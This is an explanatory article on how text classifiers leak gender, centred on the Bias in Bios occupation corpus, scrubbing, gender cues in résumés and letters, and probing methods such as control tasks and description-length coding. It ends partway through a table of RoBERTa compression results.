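# Protected-attribute leakage in text classifiers, and whether performance gaps between groups follow social stereotypes

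## What are leakage, performance gaps and stereotypes in text classification?

Text classification is the automatic sorting of texts into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, complaint or praise, nurse or surgeon. The program that does the sorting, called a classifier, learns from examples that already have the right label. Texts about people tend to reveal more than the label requires. A biography that identifies someone as a nurse may also reveal that the nurse is a woman, even if nobody recorded her gender as data. Researchers call this leakage. A performance gap exists when a classifier recognises, say, female nurses more reliably than male ones. It is harder to tell whether such gaps follow stereotypes about men's and women's work or only the numbers of men and women who do that work, partly because the two are easy to confuse.

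### Predicting an occupation from a biography

Much of the evidence comes from a single task. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) took short online biographies, removed the first sentence, which states the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. In their invented example, the first sentence describes Nancy Lee as a registered nurse. The classifier has to predict "nurse" from the remaining text, which describes her as having graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and having years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. A human reader might also consider "surgeon" or "dietitian".

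Recruiters have a practical reason to automate this. Systems that advertise vacancies and search for candidates use people's online profiles, and they require at least each person's current occupation. Some networking platforms store it in a separate field, but most personal websites don't, so recruiters read them one by one. Employers already automate related steps in hiring. *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. According to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*, these employers use automation mostly to filter candidates at an early stage.

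Guessing someone's current job is a much smaller task than judging whether to hire them. But if a search tool misclassifies a surgeon, it will leave her off the list of surgeons, and she won't hear about the vacancy.

### The Bias in Bios corpus

To get enough biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen of its crawls, from 2014 to 2018, for lines that begin with two capitalised words (a likely name), followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's standard list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged some titles ("economics professor" became "professor") and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly words). The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. The researchers used 65 per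 cent of the biographies for training, 10 per cent for validation (checking and adjusting the classifier during development) and 25 per cent for the final test. They sampled each occupation separately so that all three parts have the same mix of occupations.

The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies, which are usually written in the third person, and not from asking the subjects. Microsoft's notes on the code describe the label as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". The same code produces a second version of every biography without explicit gender indicators (first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs"). Researchers call this scrubbing, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it narrows the performance gaps without closing them. Because users rebuild the corpus from the web with a script, copies vary a little. LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a much-used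 copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has 396,189 biographies, 46.1 per cent of them about women.

Gender labels based on "he" and "she" leave out everyone whom neither word fits, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. People with professional biographies on the web are also unrepresentative of the workforce, since nearly 30 per cent of those in the corpus are professors. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this undermines their findings, which seems fair for comparing men and women within one occupation, but less so for estimating how large the gaps would be among actual job applicants. Each person also has only one correct occupation label, so a surgeon who is also a professor is labelled with whichever of the two the biography's first sentence mentions.

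Many of these biographies were written by their subjects and others by a colleague or a press office, but the corpus does not record which. If the biographies of male and female architects differ in wording, the cause could therefore be how women and men present themselves, how other people present them, or a difference in the kind of architecture they practise.

### Representations, classifiers and leakage

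A classifier works on numbers, so each text must first be turned into a vector, a list of numbers called its representation. The simplest representation, the bag of words, has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. With a vocabulary of just *surgery*, *patient*, *court* and *she*, the rest of Nancy Lee's biography becomes (1, 1, 0, 1) before scrubbing and (1, 1, 0, 0) after. De-Arteaga and colleagues also used word embeddings, which give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and averaged these vectors over the biography. Their third representation came from a neural network that processes the words in sequence and learns how to represent the text while learning the task. For the two simpler representations, the classifier was logistic regression. For each occupation, it multiplies every entry of the vector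 by a learned weight and adds up the results, then picks the occupation with the highest total.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write a text classifier as $f(x) = c(h(x))$, where the encoder $h$ turns the text $x$ into a vector and $c$ turns the vector into a label. They use "protected attribute" to mean a factor, such as gender or race, that should not affect a decision about a person. Leaving the attribute out of the data is not enough, because other features, such as a degree from a women's college, can act as proxies for it.

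Elazar and Goldberg say that a protected attribute has leaked if another classifier, usually called a probe, can be trained to predict it from $h(x)$ with better accuracy than chance. If no probe can predict gender from $h(x)$ better than chance, the label that $c$ assigns cannot depend on gender. But leakage does not imply that the label depends on gender, because $c$ may give no weight to the entries of the vector that encode it.

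A probe can predict gender with well over 50 per cent accuracy even when the vector holds nothing about gender beyond the person's occupation, so 50 per cent is not always the right baseline for chance. *Balancing the Scales* (2024), a paper on training fairer classifiers, reports 17,236 women and 1,735 men among the nurses in the corpus, and 1,972 women and 11,301 men among the surgeons. If a probe could extract only which of these two occupations a biography belongs to, it could answer "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon and be right in 28,537 of 32,244 cases, or 88.5 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg, who worked with Twitter messages, avoid this problem by training and testing the probe on balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women under each label. On such data, guessing gender from the label is right 50 per cent of the time.

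*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies images, distinguishes two sources of information about the attribute. Imputation is what the task label alone implies about it. Conditional leakage is the extra information that the vector carries about the attribute among people who share a label. The distinction is useful for occupation classifiers. Labelling someone a nurse reveals that the person is probably a woman, because most nurses are women, but a classifier could in principle conceal which nurses are men.

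Some recruitment software makes such predictions deliberately. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* (2024) describes tools that inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their applications, or from their names alone, often without their knowledge.

### True positive rates and the gap between them

Leakage concerns what is in the vector. The performance gap concerns what comes out at the other end, and the usual measure of it starts from the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people who truly belong to a class whom the classifier assigns to it. For gender $g$ and occupation $y$,

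$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\ Y = y),$$

where $Y$ is the person's actual occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. The TPR gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men in the same occupation.

In an invented test set of 200 female and 50 male nurses, a classifier labels 180 of the women and 35 of the men correctly. The TPRs are 180/200 = 0.90 for women and 35/50 = 0.70 for men, so the gap is +0.20. Having four times as many women does not affect the gap, because each rate is divided by the size of its own group. The gap does reduce men's share, from 20 per cent of all the nurses to about 16 per cent of those labelled correctly (35 of 215).

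The measure is unstable for small groups. *Balancing the Scales* reports 136 women among the rappers, so a test set containing a quarter of the corpus has about 34 of them, and classifying one biography differently changes their TPR by about three percentage points.

The TPR also ignores false positives. If the classifier labelled ten female dietitians as nurses, the TPR for nurses would not change, but precision, the share of predicted nurses who really are nurses, would fall. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) describes two fairness standards based on these measures. Equality of opportunity compares groups by TPR, also known as recall, and predictive parity compares them by precision. A classifier can meet one standard and fail the other. The TPR is a natural choice for recruitment, since a low TPR means that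 the system passes over qualified people.

### Four quantities that go by the name of bias

The word "bias" covers much more than TPR gaps. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), the literature increasingly treats bias as a family of context-dependent measurements. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) distinguish four of these measurements, which they consider largely uncorrelated.

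One is leakage itself, or how well a probe can decode a protected attribute from the vectors.

Association bias is a matter of individual words: a systematic difference in how closely a model links words for different groups to other concepts, such as job titles. A simple measure takes the vectors for *man*, *woman* and *doctor* and computes

$$\cos(v_{\text{man}}, v_{\text{doctor}}) - \cos(v_{\text{woman}}, v_{\text{doctor}}),$$

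where the cosine is larger the more nearly two vectors point in the same direction. A positive result places *doctor* closer to *man*. No classifier and no biography comes into this. There is also a choice of yardstick, as Cabello and colleagues point out. One can ask whether the model's association is stronger than the one in the underlying data, or whether it departs from an ideal in which *doctor* is equally far from both words.

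Performance can also differ between texts about different groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence where a nurse treats a farmer because "she" was screaming, the program should pick the farmer, but it may do so less often than when the pronoun is "he". The TPR gap for biographies also measures this kind of difference.

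Performance on texts written by a group is different from performance on texts that mention the group. Cabello and colleagues give the example of people with dyslexia, whose spelling varies more than other people's. A model may handle their writing badly even if it never mentions dyslexia. Empirical fairness means equal performance across groups of people, and Cabello and colleagues apply the term to the people who use a system and write its input. By that definition, the pronoun test does not measure empirical fairness, even when its results are unequal. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues instead call measurements on word vectors intrinsic and all performance gaps extrinsic, whether the group wrote the text or only appears in it.

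*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar separation for gender in language, distinguishing the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses, and the person speaking. Each can affect the wording in its own way. For example, a reference letter may be about a woman but written by a man. In Bias in Bios, the gender label always belongs to the subject, but it is also the author's gender when subjects wrote their own biographies. The corpus does not record authorship, so researchers cannot separate these biographies from those written by someone else.

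### Stereotypes and gender ratios

A stereotype is a belief. Following the psychological literature, *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes stereotypes from the attitudes (prejudice) and behaviour (discrimination) they can influence. Definitions differ in emphasis. According to *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the EU and the UN define gender stereotypes as preconceptions about what women and men are like and which roles belong to them. *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, a review of research on workplace discrimination, describes them as shared beliefs that affect how people judge others, whether or not the beliefs are accurate.

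An occupation's gender ratio is calculated by counting the people in it, so it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the occupation. According to *Balancing the Scales*, women are 91 per cent of the nurses in the corpus and 15 per cent of the surgeons. *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios* (Kim, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these real gender ratios from perceived ones, which are people's impressions of who does a job.

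Psychologists measure perceived and actual gender ratios in different ways. In *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) took perceived ratios from a survey in which 281 English-speaking respondents estimated the proportions of women and men in 422 roles, on an eleven-point scale from no women to all women. The researchers told respondents to think of the real proportions, not of how things ought to be. They took the actual ratios mainly from British employment statistics, which don't list every role separately. Zoologists, for instance, appear only within a broader group of biological scientists and biochemists.

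Even a perceived ratio captures only part of a stereotype. Two people may give the same answer on the scale, that nine nurses in ten are women, while one thinks men are just as suited to the work and the other believes it calls for a woman's temperament. Kim and colleagues count such beliefs about who suits a role as part of gender stereotypicality.

Machine learning researchers have often not measured which associations people consider stereotypes. Wang and colleagues object that researchers tend to rely on their own intuitions instead, and so may label a link stereotypical when the wider public does not. Wang and colleagues gave 80 Americans the names of everyday objects, from handbags to traffic lights, and asked them to mark each as stereotypically associated with men, with women or with neither.

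## How does a text reveal gender after names and pronouns are removed?

De-Arteaga and colleagues scrubbed each biography by removing only the subject's first name and eleven words: *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *Mr*, *Mrs* and *Ms*. In Nancy Lee's biography, this removes only "She" and "Nancy". Surnames remain, as do words such as *wife*, *mother* and *actress*. A scrubbed biography can still mention that its subject lives with a husband and two children.

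### Guessing gender from scrubbed biographies

Scrubbing would be enough if the biographies of men and women in the same occupation differed only in the deleted words. De-Arteaga and colleagues write this condition as

$$P(\tilde{X} = \tilde{x} \mid G = \text{female},\ Y = y) = P(\tilde{X} = \tilde{x} \mid G = \text{male},\ Y = y),$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the scrubbed biography, $G$ the subject's gender and $Y$ the occupation. If it held, a classifier that sees only $\tilde{X}$ would have the same TPR for women and men in every occupation. It would also be impossible to tell female surgeons from male ones by their scrubbed biographies.

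To test the condition, they trained classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed text. They kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender in the training data and drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each, 42,000 in all. They balanced the test data in the same way. Logistic regression on a bag of words predicted gender correctly for 65.5 per cent of the test biographies, and their neural network did so for 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

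Because of the balancing, recognising that someone is a nurse doesn't help in guessing their gender, so the 15 to 18 points above chance must come from differences between men and women who do the same job. The balancing also removes seven occupations, including rapper, which has fewer than 1,000 training biographies in total.

An accuracy of 65.5 per cent could mean that 31 per cent of the biographies contain a decisive cue and the classifier guesses at random on the rest (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.655), or that nearly every biography leans slightly towards one gender. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to the people described, because a biography that mentions a husband may make its subject's gender almost certain while another gives no indication of it. Both classifiers are simple by current standards, so 68.2 per cent is better read as a minimum than as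 the amount of gender information in the text.

### The cues that remain

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female* were consistently among the words the network relied on most when guessing gender. They also found that a network trained to predict occupations gave *women* more weight when it had learned from scrubbed text than when pronouns were available, which suggests that the word served as a substitute for pronouns.

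Job applications contain many more such cues. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms by applicants who had reported their gender. They removed names, email addresses, a list of gendered words and all hobbies. They then trained a classifier to predict gender from the remaining text and identified the words that helped it most.

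Only some of these cues are legitimate evidence of a person's occupation. A word can reasonably count as legitimate evidence if it describes the person's work or training and would still help identify the occupation to a reader who already knew the person's gender.

Family words can reveal gender but mostly have no bearing on occupation. A classifier that treats *husband* as a sign of nursing, for example, is probably using it as a sign that the person is a woman. Removing such words loses little useful information, but listing them all is surprisingly hard. Parasurama and Sedoc's list included *she*, *mother*, *waitress* and *chairman* but not *his*, *mom*, *brother*, *lady* or *actress*, and all five missing words were among the strongest remaining cues. *Actress* is a special case because it also names an occupation. *Women* is harder to judge because in an obstetrician's biography it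 may describe the patients.

The names of gendered institutions can reveal an applicant's gender, but removing them sometimes removes relevant evidence too. In IT résumés, *Wellesley*, a women's college, was more typical of women, as were *Grace* and *Hopper*, presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. *Eagle* and *scout* were more typical of men. Among Greek letters, *zeta* and *omega* indicated women and *tau* and *epsilon* indicated men, probably because of the names of sororities and fraternities. A college's name could often be replaced by "a university" without losing much evidence of the applicant's training. But attending a computing conference is a sign that someone works in computing, and deleting the conference to hide the applicant's gender deletes that evidence.

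Leisure activities can also reveal gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that they associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. They asked language models to guess each candidate's gender and scored the guesses by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the two genders. Random guessing scores about 0.5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 both on the neutral résumés and after languages were added. Its score rose to 0.77 when activities were added as well, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Human volunteers scored 0.96 on the complete résumés.

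The researchers chose stereotypical markers (building custom PCs for men, baking pastries for women), so the experiment shows how quickly several cues add up but doesn't measure how much real hobbies reveal. In the American IT résumés, deleting hobbies made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues concede that a robotics club may be a sign of technical interest, which an employer could reasonably value. Considering an applicant's interest in baking is harder to defend unless the job involves baking.

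Specialisation within an occupation is the clearest case of legitimate evidence, and De-Arteaga and colleagues give it as one of two possible explanations for what their classifiers detected. In the IT résumés, *pediatric* and *nutritional* were among the adjectives that pointed to women, while *mechanical* and *solar* were among those that pointed to men. A children's surgeon has good reason to mention children, and nobody can remove the gender information in that word without also removing information about her work.

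Another explanation is that men and women describe themselves differently. Women's IT résumés contained more of the verbs *organized*, *planned* and *volunteered* and the adverbs *collaboratively* and *diligently*, while men's contained more of *overhauled*, *surpassed* and *founded*. Two people who ran the same project could describe it with either set of words, so the choice is poor evidence of what they do. But some of these words also report facts, since founding a company is different from organizing its events.

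Grammar is a separate source of cues in languages that mark gender on nouns. A German consultant is a *Berater* if male and usually a *Beraterin* if female, so almost every job title on a woman's résumé can disclose her gender. An editor can remove the ending without losing any information about her occupation, which is unusual for a gender cue.

### How much would have to go

Deleting every word that correlates with gender, whatever its type, would be simpler, but De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted each word's frequency against its correlation with gender and concluded that this was not feasible. Parasurama and Sedoc tried a similar approach.

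The researchers first paired each man's résumé with that of a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. The resulting 174,000 pairs stopped the classifier from relying on the kind of job, as balancing the biographies had. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman's résumé a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

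After names, gendered words and hobbies were removed, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.75 at predicting gender. A neural network that uses context scored 0.82, so a good deal of the gender information lay in how words were combined. The researchers then deleted increasing numbers of the words most useful to this network.

| Further words deleted | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| none | 0.82 |
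| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

A second model used the same shortened résumés to predict whether the firm had called the applicant back. It performed as well as before until the AUROC for predicting gender fell to about 0.7, then got worse, and was useless by the time gender was nearly hidden. Deleting text can therefore remove some of the gender signal, but not much, without making the callback predictions worse.

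Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain either model after the deletions. A gender classifier trained on the shortened résumés might have used other cues, so the lower rows of the table probably understate how much gender information was left. A retrained screening model might also have performed better on the shortened résumés.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology, 2,787 about women and 6,205 about men. Letters are a useful comparison because someone other than the applicant always writes them, and these applicants all wanted the same kind of post. With only the names hidden, DistilBERT, a small language model, identified the applicant's gender almost perfectly. The researchers then converted every explicitly male word to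 its female counterpart (*he* to *she*, *father* to *mother*, *fraternity* to *sorority*) and retrained the model.

Its accuracy dropped to 63 per cent. Men are the subject of 69 per cent of the letters, so always answering "man" would have been more accurate, although Alexander and colleagues call the result well above chance. The model recognised 40 per cent of the women and 74 per cent of the men. The average of these, 57 per cent, is better evidence of leakage, because guessing would give 50. The model's macro F1 was 0.58. The signal is real but weaker than in the biographies. The more thorough word list, the single specialty and the smaller amount of training data may each explain some of the difference.

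Next they masked the ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives most typical of each gender. Words that pointed to women included *humanitarian*, *delightful* and *children*, and those that pointed to men included *military*, *combat* and *humble*. DistilBERT's macro F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.55, a drop small enough to be chance on a test set of about 900 letters. Llama 2, a larger model, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, the same score as answering "man" every time, so it had apparently stopped distinguishing the letters. The masking may have removed the cues, but the retraining may simply have failed, and the other models still did slightly better than chance.

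Masking words such as *combat* and *leadership* also removes information a selection committee may want. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that a purely technical fix is possible.

### Résumés written by language models

In all of these texts, the cues could come from real differences between men's and women's careers. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) ruled that out in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* by having language models write résumés from the same profile under different names. They combined each of 30 anonymous applicant profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, ten for each pairing of male or female with German or Turkish, so each model wrote 1,200 résumés in German.

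The researchers then deleted the names and personal details, changed *Beraterin* to *Berater*, and merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman). They trained a logistic regression on the remaining words and tested it on unseen profiles. Random guessing would have been 50 per cent accurate for both attributes.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish name guessed correctly |
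|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Most of the gender leakage came from a handful of words. For a woman's name, the models tended to write *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist that people use to be inclusive. For a man's name, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, and Gemini was more likely to write *Profi*. Merging *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau*, its female equivalent, didn't help, because the models tended to use *Fachkraft* instead of *Fachfrau*, which made the neutral word a marker of women.

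On average, the classifier needed about five words for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and seven for Gemini's, whereas Parasurama and Sedoc had to delete tens of thousands of words from résumés written by people. Leakage introduced by a language model may therefore be easier to remove once found, though the next model may well reveal gender through different words. Stereotyped description played a smaller part. Qwen used *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented") more often for men, but Leininger and colleagues found no consistent gender difference across the models in assertive and caring language.

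The near-chance results for origin suggest only that these models add little information about origin to a fixed profile. A real applicant who lists Turkish as a native language still reveals a good deal about their origin. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore résumés, Gemini 3 Flash identified the applicant's ethnicity almost every time from the listed languages alone.

### Do language models remove cues when they rewrite a text?

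If deleting words is too crude, a language model could perhaps rewrite the text to remove the cues and keep the content. Privacy researchers have worked on a similar problem for medical and legal documents. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to guess people's sex from 1,249 short patient histories and 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, after software had removed the names. The model's AUROC on the patient histories was 0.89.

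A rule-based editor then searched for words that reveal sex and replaced them with neutral ones (*he* with *they*) or blanked them out. It altered 1.3 per cent of the characters in the patient histories, and the AUROC fell to 0.73. A published anonymiser that paraphrases text with a language model altered 52 per cent of the characters and brought the AUROC to 0.72, only slightly lower, while losing about a third of the content that the rule-based editor kept. For the first person named in each court judgment, the rule-based editor lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.62, but that figure is very uncertain because only 14 of these 98 people were women.

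Duong and colleagues also applied the rule-based editor to 500 biographies from the Bias in Bios corpus, and it reduced leakage there too. A cruder editor that neutralised the cues for everyone mentioned, not just the subject, reduced it slightly more. Words about other people can help a reader guess the subject's gender, and scrubbing leaves many of them in the text.

A failed guess does not prove that the information has gone. Duong and colleagues demonstrated this with an editor that swaps the sexes, writing *he* for *she* and *wife* for *husband*. GPT-4o-mini guessed the wrong sex for 74 per cent of the patients, so the editor looked like the best privacy tool when they counted only correct guesses. Once they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. The leak was already visible in the AUROC of 0.18, which is far below the 0.5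 expected from chance, because reliably wrong guesses can be reversed to recover the true sex.

Polishing a text with a language model can weaken cues to the gender of its author, as opposed to the person described, even when the author isn't trying to hide it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on original texts, and these predicted the author's gender with an F1 of 0.69. The score fell to 0.62 after GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrased or corrected the texts; guessing would score 0.50. The classifiers misclassified more women as men than men as women. Polishing removed about a third of the advantage over guessing, and perhaps less, since the researchers did not train new classifiers on the polished texts. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

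Rewriting can also add gender to a text that had none. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite short texts as journalism or comedy. When the original contained *he* or *she*, the models got the person's gender wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. When it contained *they* or no pronoun, they often added a gendered pronoun that followed stereotypes, such as *she* for a nurse and *he* for a doctor. In one case, a model described a social worker of unstated gender as a "nice lady". When a person's description suggested neither gender, the models used *he* more often than *she*.

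If a recruiter's software summarises a biography after its names and pronouns have been removed, the summary may include guessed pronouns. If the model guesses only from the occupation, the pronouns add no information about the individual, so a gender-prediction test balanced by occupation would not detect them. But the classifier could then receive a summary that calls a male nurse "she".

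## How can one tell whether a model's internal vectors encode gender?

A biography may contain cues to its subject's gender that are missing from the vector a classifier computes from it. A network that learns to recognise surgeons could in principle keep information about medical vocabulary and discard the gender cues. Inspecting the vector can't settle this, because its hundreds or thousands of entries have no obvious individual meaning. Researchers therefore train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the vector and measure how well it does, although the results are easy to misread.

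### Training a probe

Researchers first freeze the model's weights so that training the probe can't change them. They run each biography through the model and save the resulting vector. Then they train the probe to predict gender from the saved vectors and test it on biographies not used in training. If the weights weren't frozen, training could teach the model itself to detect gender, and a good score would not show that the information was there before.

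Testing on unseen biographies is essential. The smaller version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for classification, produces vectors with 768 entries. With that many entries, even a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of them, can almost always fit the genders of 500 biographies perfectly, including genders assigned at random.

If the test data are balanced by gender within each occupation, random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A second baseline is the probe's accuracy on a model with random weights. A probe can still recover a good deal from such a model, because an untrained network scrambles its input without destroying it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. The probes were 97.8 per cent accurate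 on the trained model and 95.7 per cent accurate when the weights above its bottom layer were replaced with random numbers, so most of the accuracy did not depend on what those upper layers had learned.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing a trained model with the random model helps show whether training made gender easier to extract. But if gender can be extracted from a model's vectors, that is a privacy concern whether or not training caused it.

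### Control tasks

A high score on unseen data can still reflect the probe's own learning more than the structure of the vectors. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so *dog* might always be labelled a preposition. These labels play no part in a language model's training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

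A linear probe on ELMo's vectors scored 97.2 per cent at predicting real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent at predicting random ones, a difference, called selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real labels, at 97.3 per cent, but it did nearly as well on the random ones, at 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6 per cent and barely changed its score on the real ones.

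Some researchers dispute that a probe should be bad at memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity favours simple probes, which may miss information that the vectors contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control scores fell substantially when the vectors came from a random model, so the scores depend on the vectors as well as on the probe. Both objections seem right, but they are stronger arguments against choosing a probe by its selectivity than against treating low selectivity as a warning.

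The first objection matters more for leakage, where the danger is failing to detect gender information that is present. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a test on word vectors treated with LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use to predict an attribute. A more flexible probe still recovered gender with 96.3 per cent accuracy, which a linear probe alone would have missed. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that gender is absent unless other kinds of probe have failed too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses three further kinds of probe to check an erasure method on vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies. They predicted gender with 54.3 to 56.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.7 per cent for always guessing the more common gender.

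Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't transfer directly to biographies. A probe can memorise random labels for words because words recur, but each biography normally appears only once, so a probe couldn't predict its random gender label in the test data. Occupations do recur, so a suitable control would shuffle the real gender labels among the people in each occupation. The share of nurses labelled as women would stay at 91 per cent, but the labels would no longer depend on the individual biographies. A probe could then succeed only by recognising the occupation and guessing its majority gender. Any advantage of the real probe over this control would come from differences between men and women who do the same job.

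*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to probes that predict success from vectors taken at different positions in a language model's chain of reasoning. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control shuffles the labels within each position. The real probes outperform this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5, so position can't fully explain their performance.

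### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov proposed measuring how hard it is to learn the labels from the vectors, as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. Suppose two people both have the vectors of 1,000 biographies, half of them about women, but only one knows the genders and has to send them to the other. Sending each gender separately takes one bit, a 0 or a 1, so the list takes 1,000 bits. It also takes 1,000 bits if the receiver can guess the genders from the vectors no better than by flipping a coin.

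If the vectors encode gender, a probe can shorten the message that transmits the gender labels. When the probe gives the correct gender a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9, 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, and 3.3 bits when the probe is confidently wrong and $p$ is 0.1.

The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, and the method called online coding takes this into account. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full price. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end. With $n$ labels of $K$ kinds, and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total cost is

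$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Compression is the cost without a probe, $n \log_2 K$, divided by $L$.

If the first block contains 100 of the 1,000 gender labels, it takes 100 bits. If the other 900 labels take 150 bits, the total is 250 and the compression is 1,000/250 = 4. To encode those 900 labels in 150 bits, the probes need to give the correct gender a geometric mean probability of about 0.89. A compression of 1 means that the vectors didn't reduce the number of bits. Compression can fall below 1 if the early probes make enough confident mistakes.

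A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks poorly, which lengthens the description even if the probe is accurate by the end. This is how the method detects memorisation. On the bottom layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's random labels took 302 kilobits to send with Voita and Titov's probe, while real parts of speech took 173. Accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better, since the probe scored 96.3 per cent on them and 93.7 per cent on parts of speech. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and description length never did.

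De-Arteaga and colleagues' 65.5 per cent accuracy in predicting gender from scrubbed biographies could mean that some texts contain decisive cues and the rest contain none, or that all contain weak cues. Description length also distinguishes these two cases. Excluding the bits needed for learning, encoding the gender labels of 1,000 biographies would take about 690 bits in the first case and 930 in the second.

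Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, applied the method to RoBERTa and the Bias in Bios corpus. They ran a linear probe on the vector that the occupation classifier uses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The last column of the table converts their compression scores into the approximate code length for 1,000 labels.

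| Version of RoBERTa | Compression of gender | Bits per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | 178 |
| Trained on general text only | 10.12 | 99 |
| Then trained to predict occupations | 4.12 | 243 |
| Then trained to predict occupations from scrubbed biographies | 1.70 | 588 |

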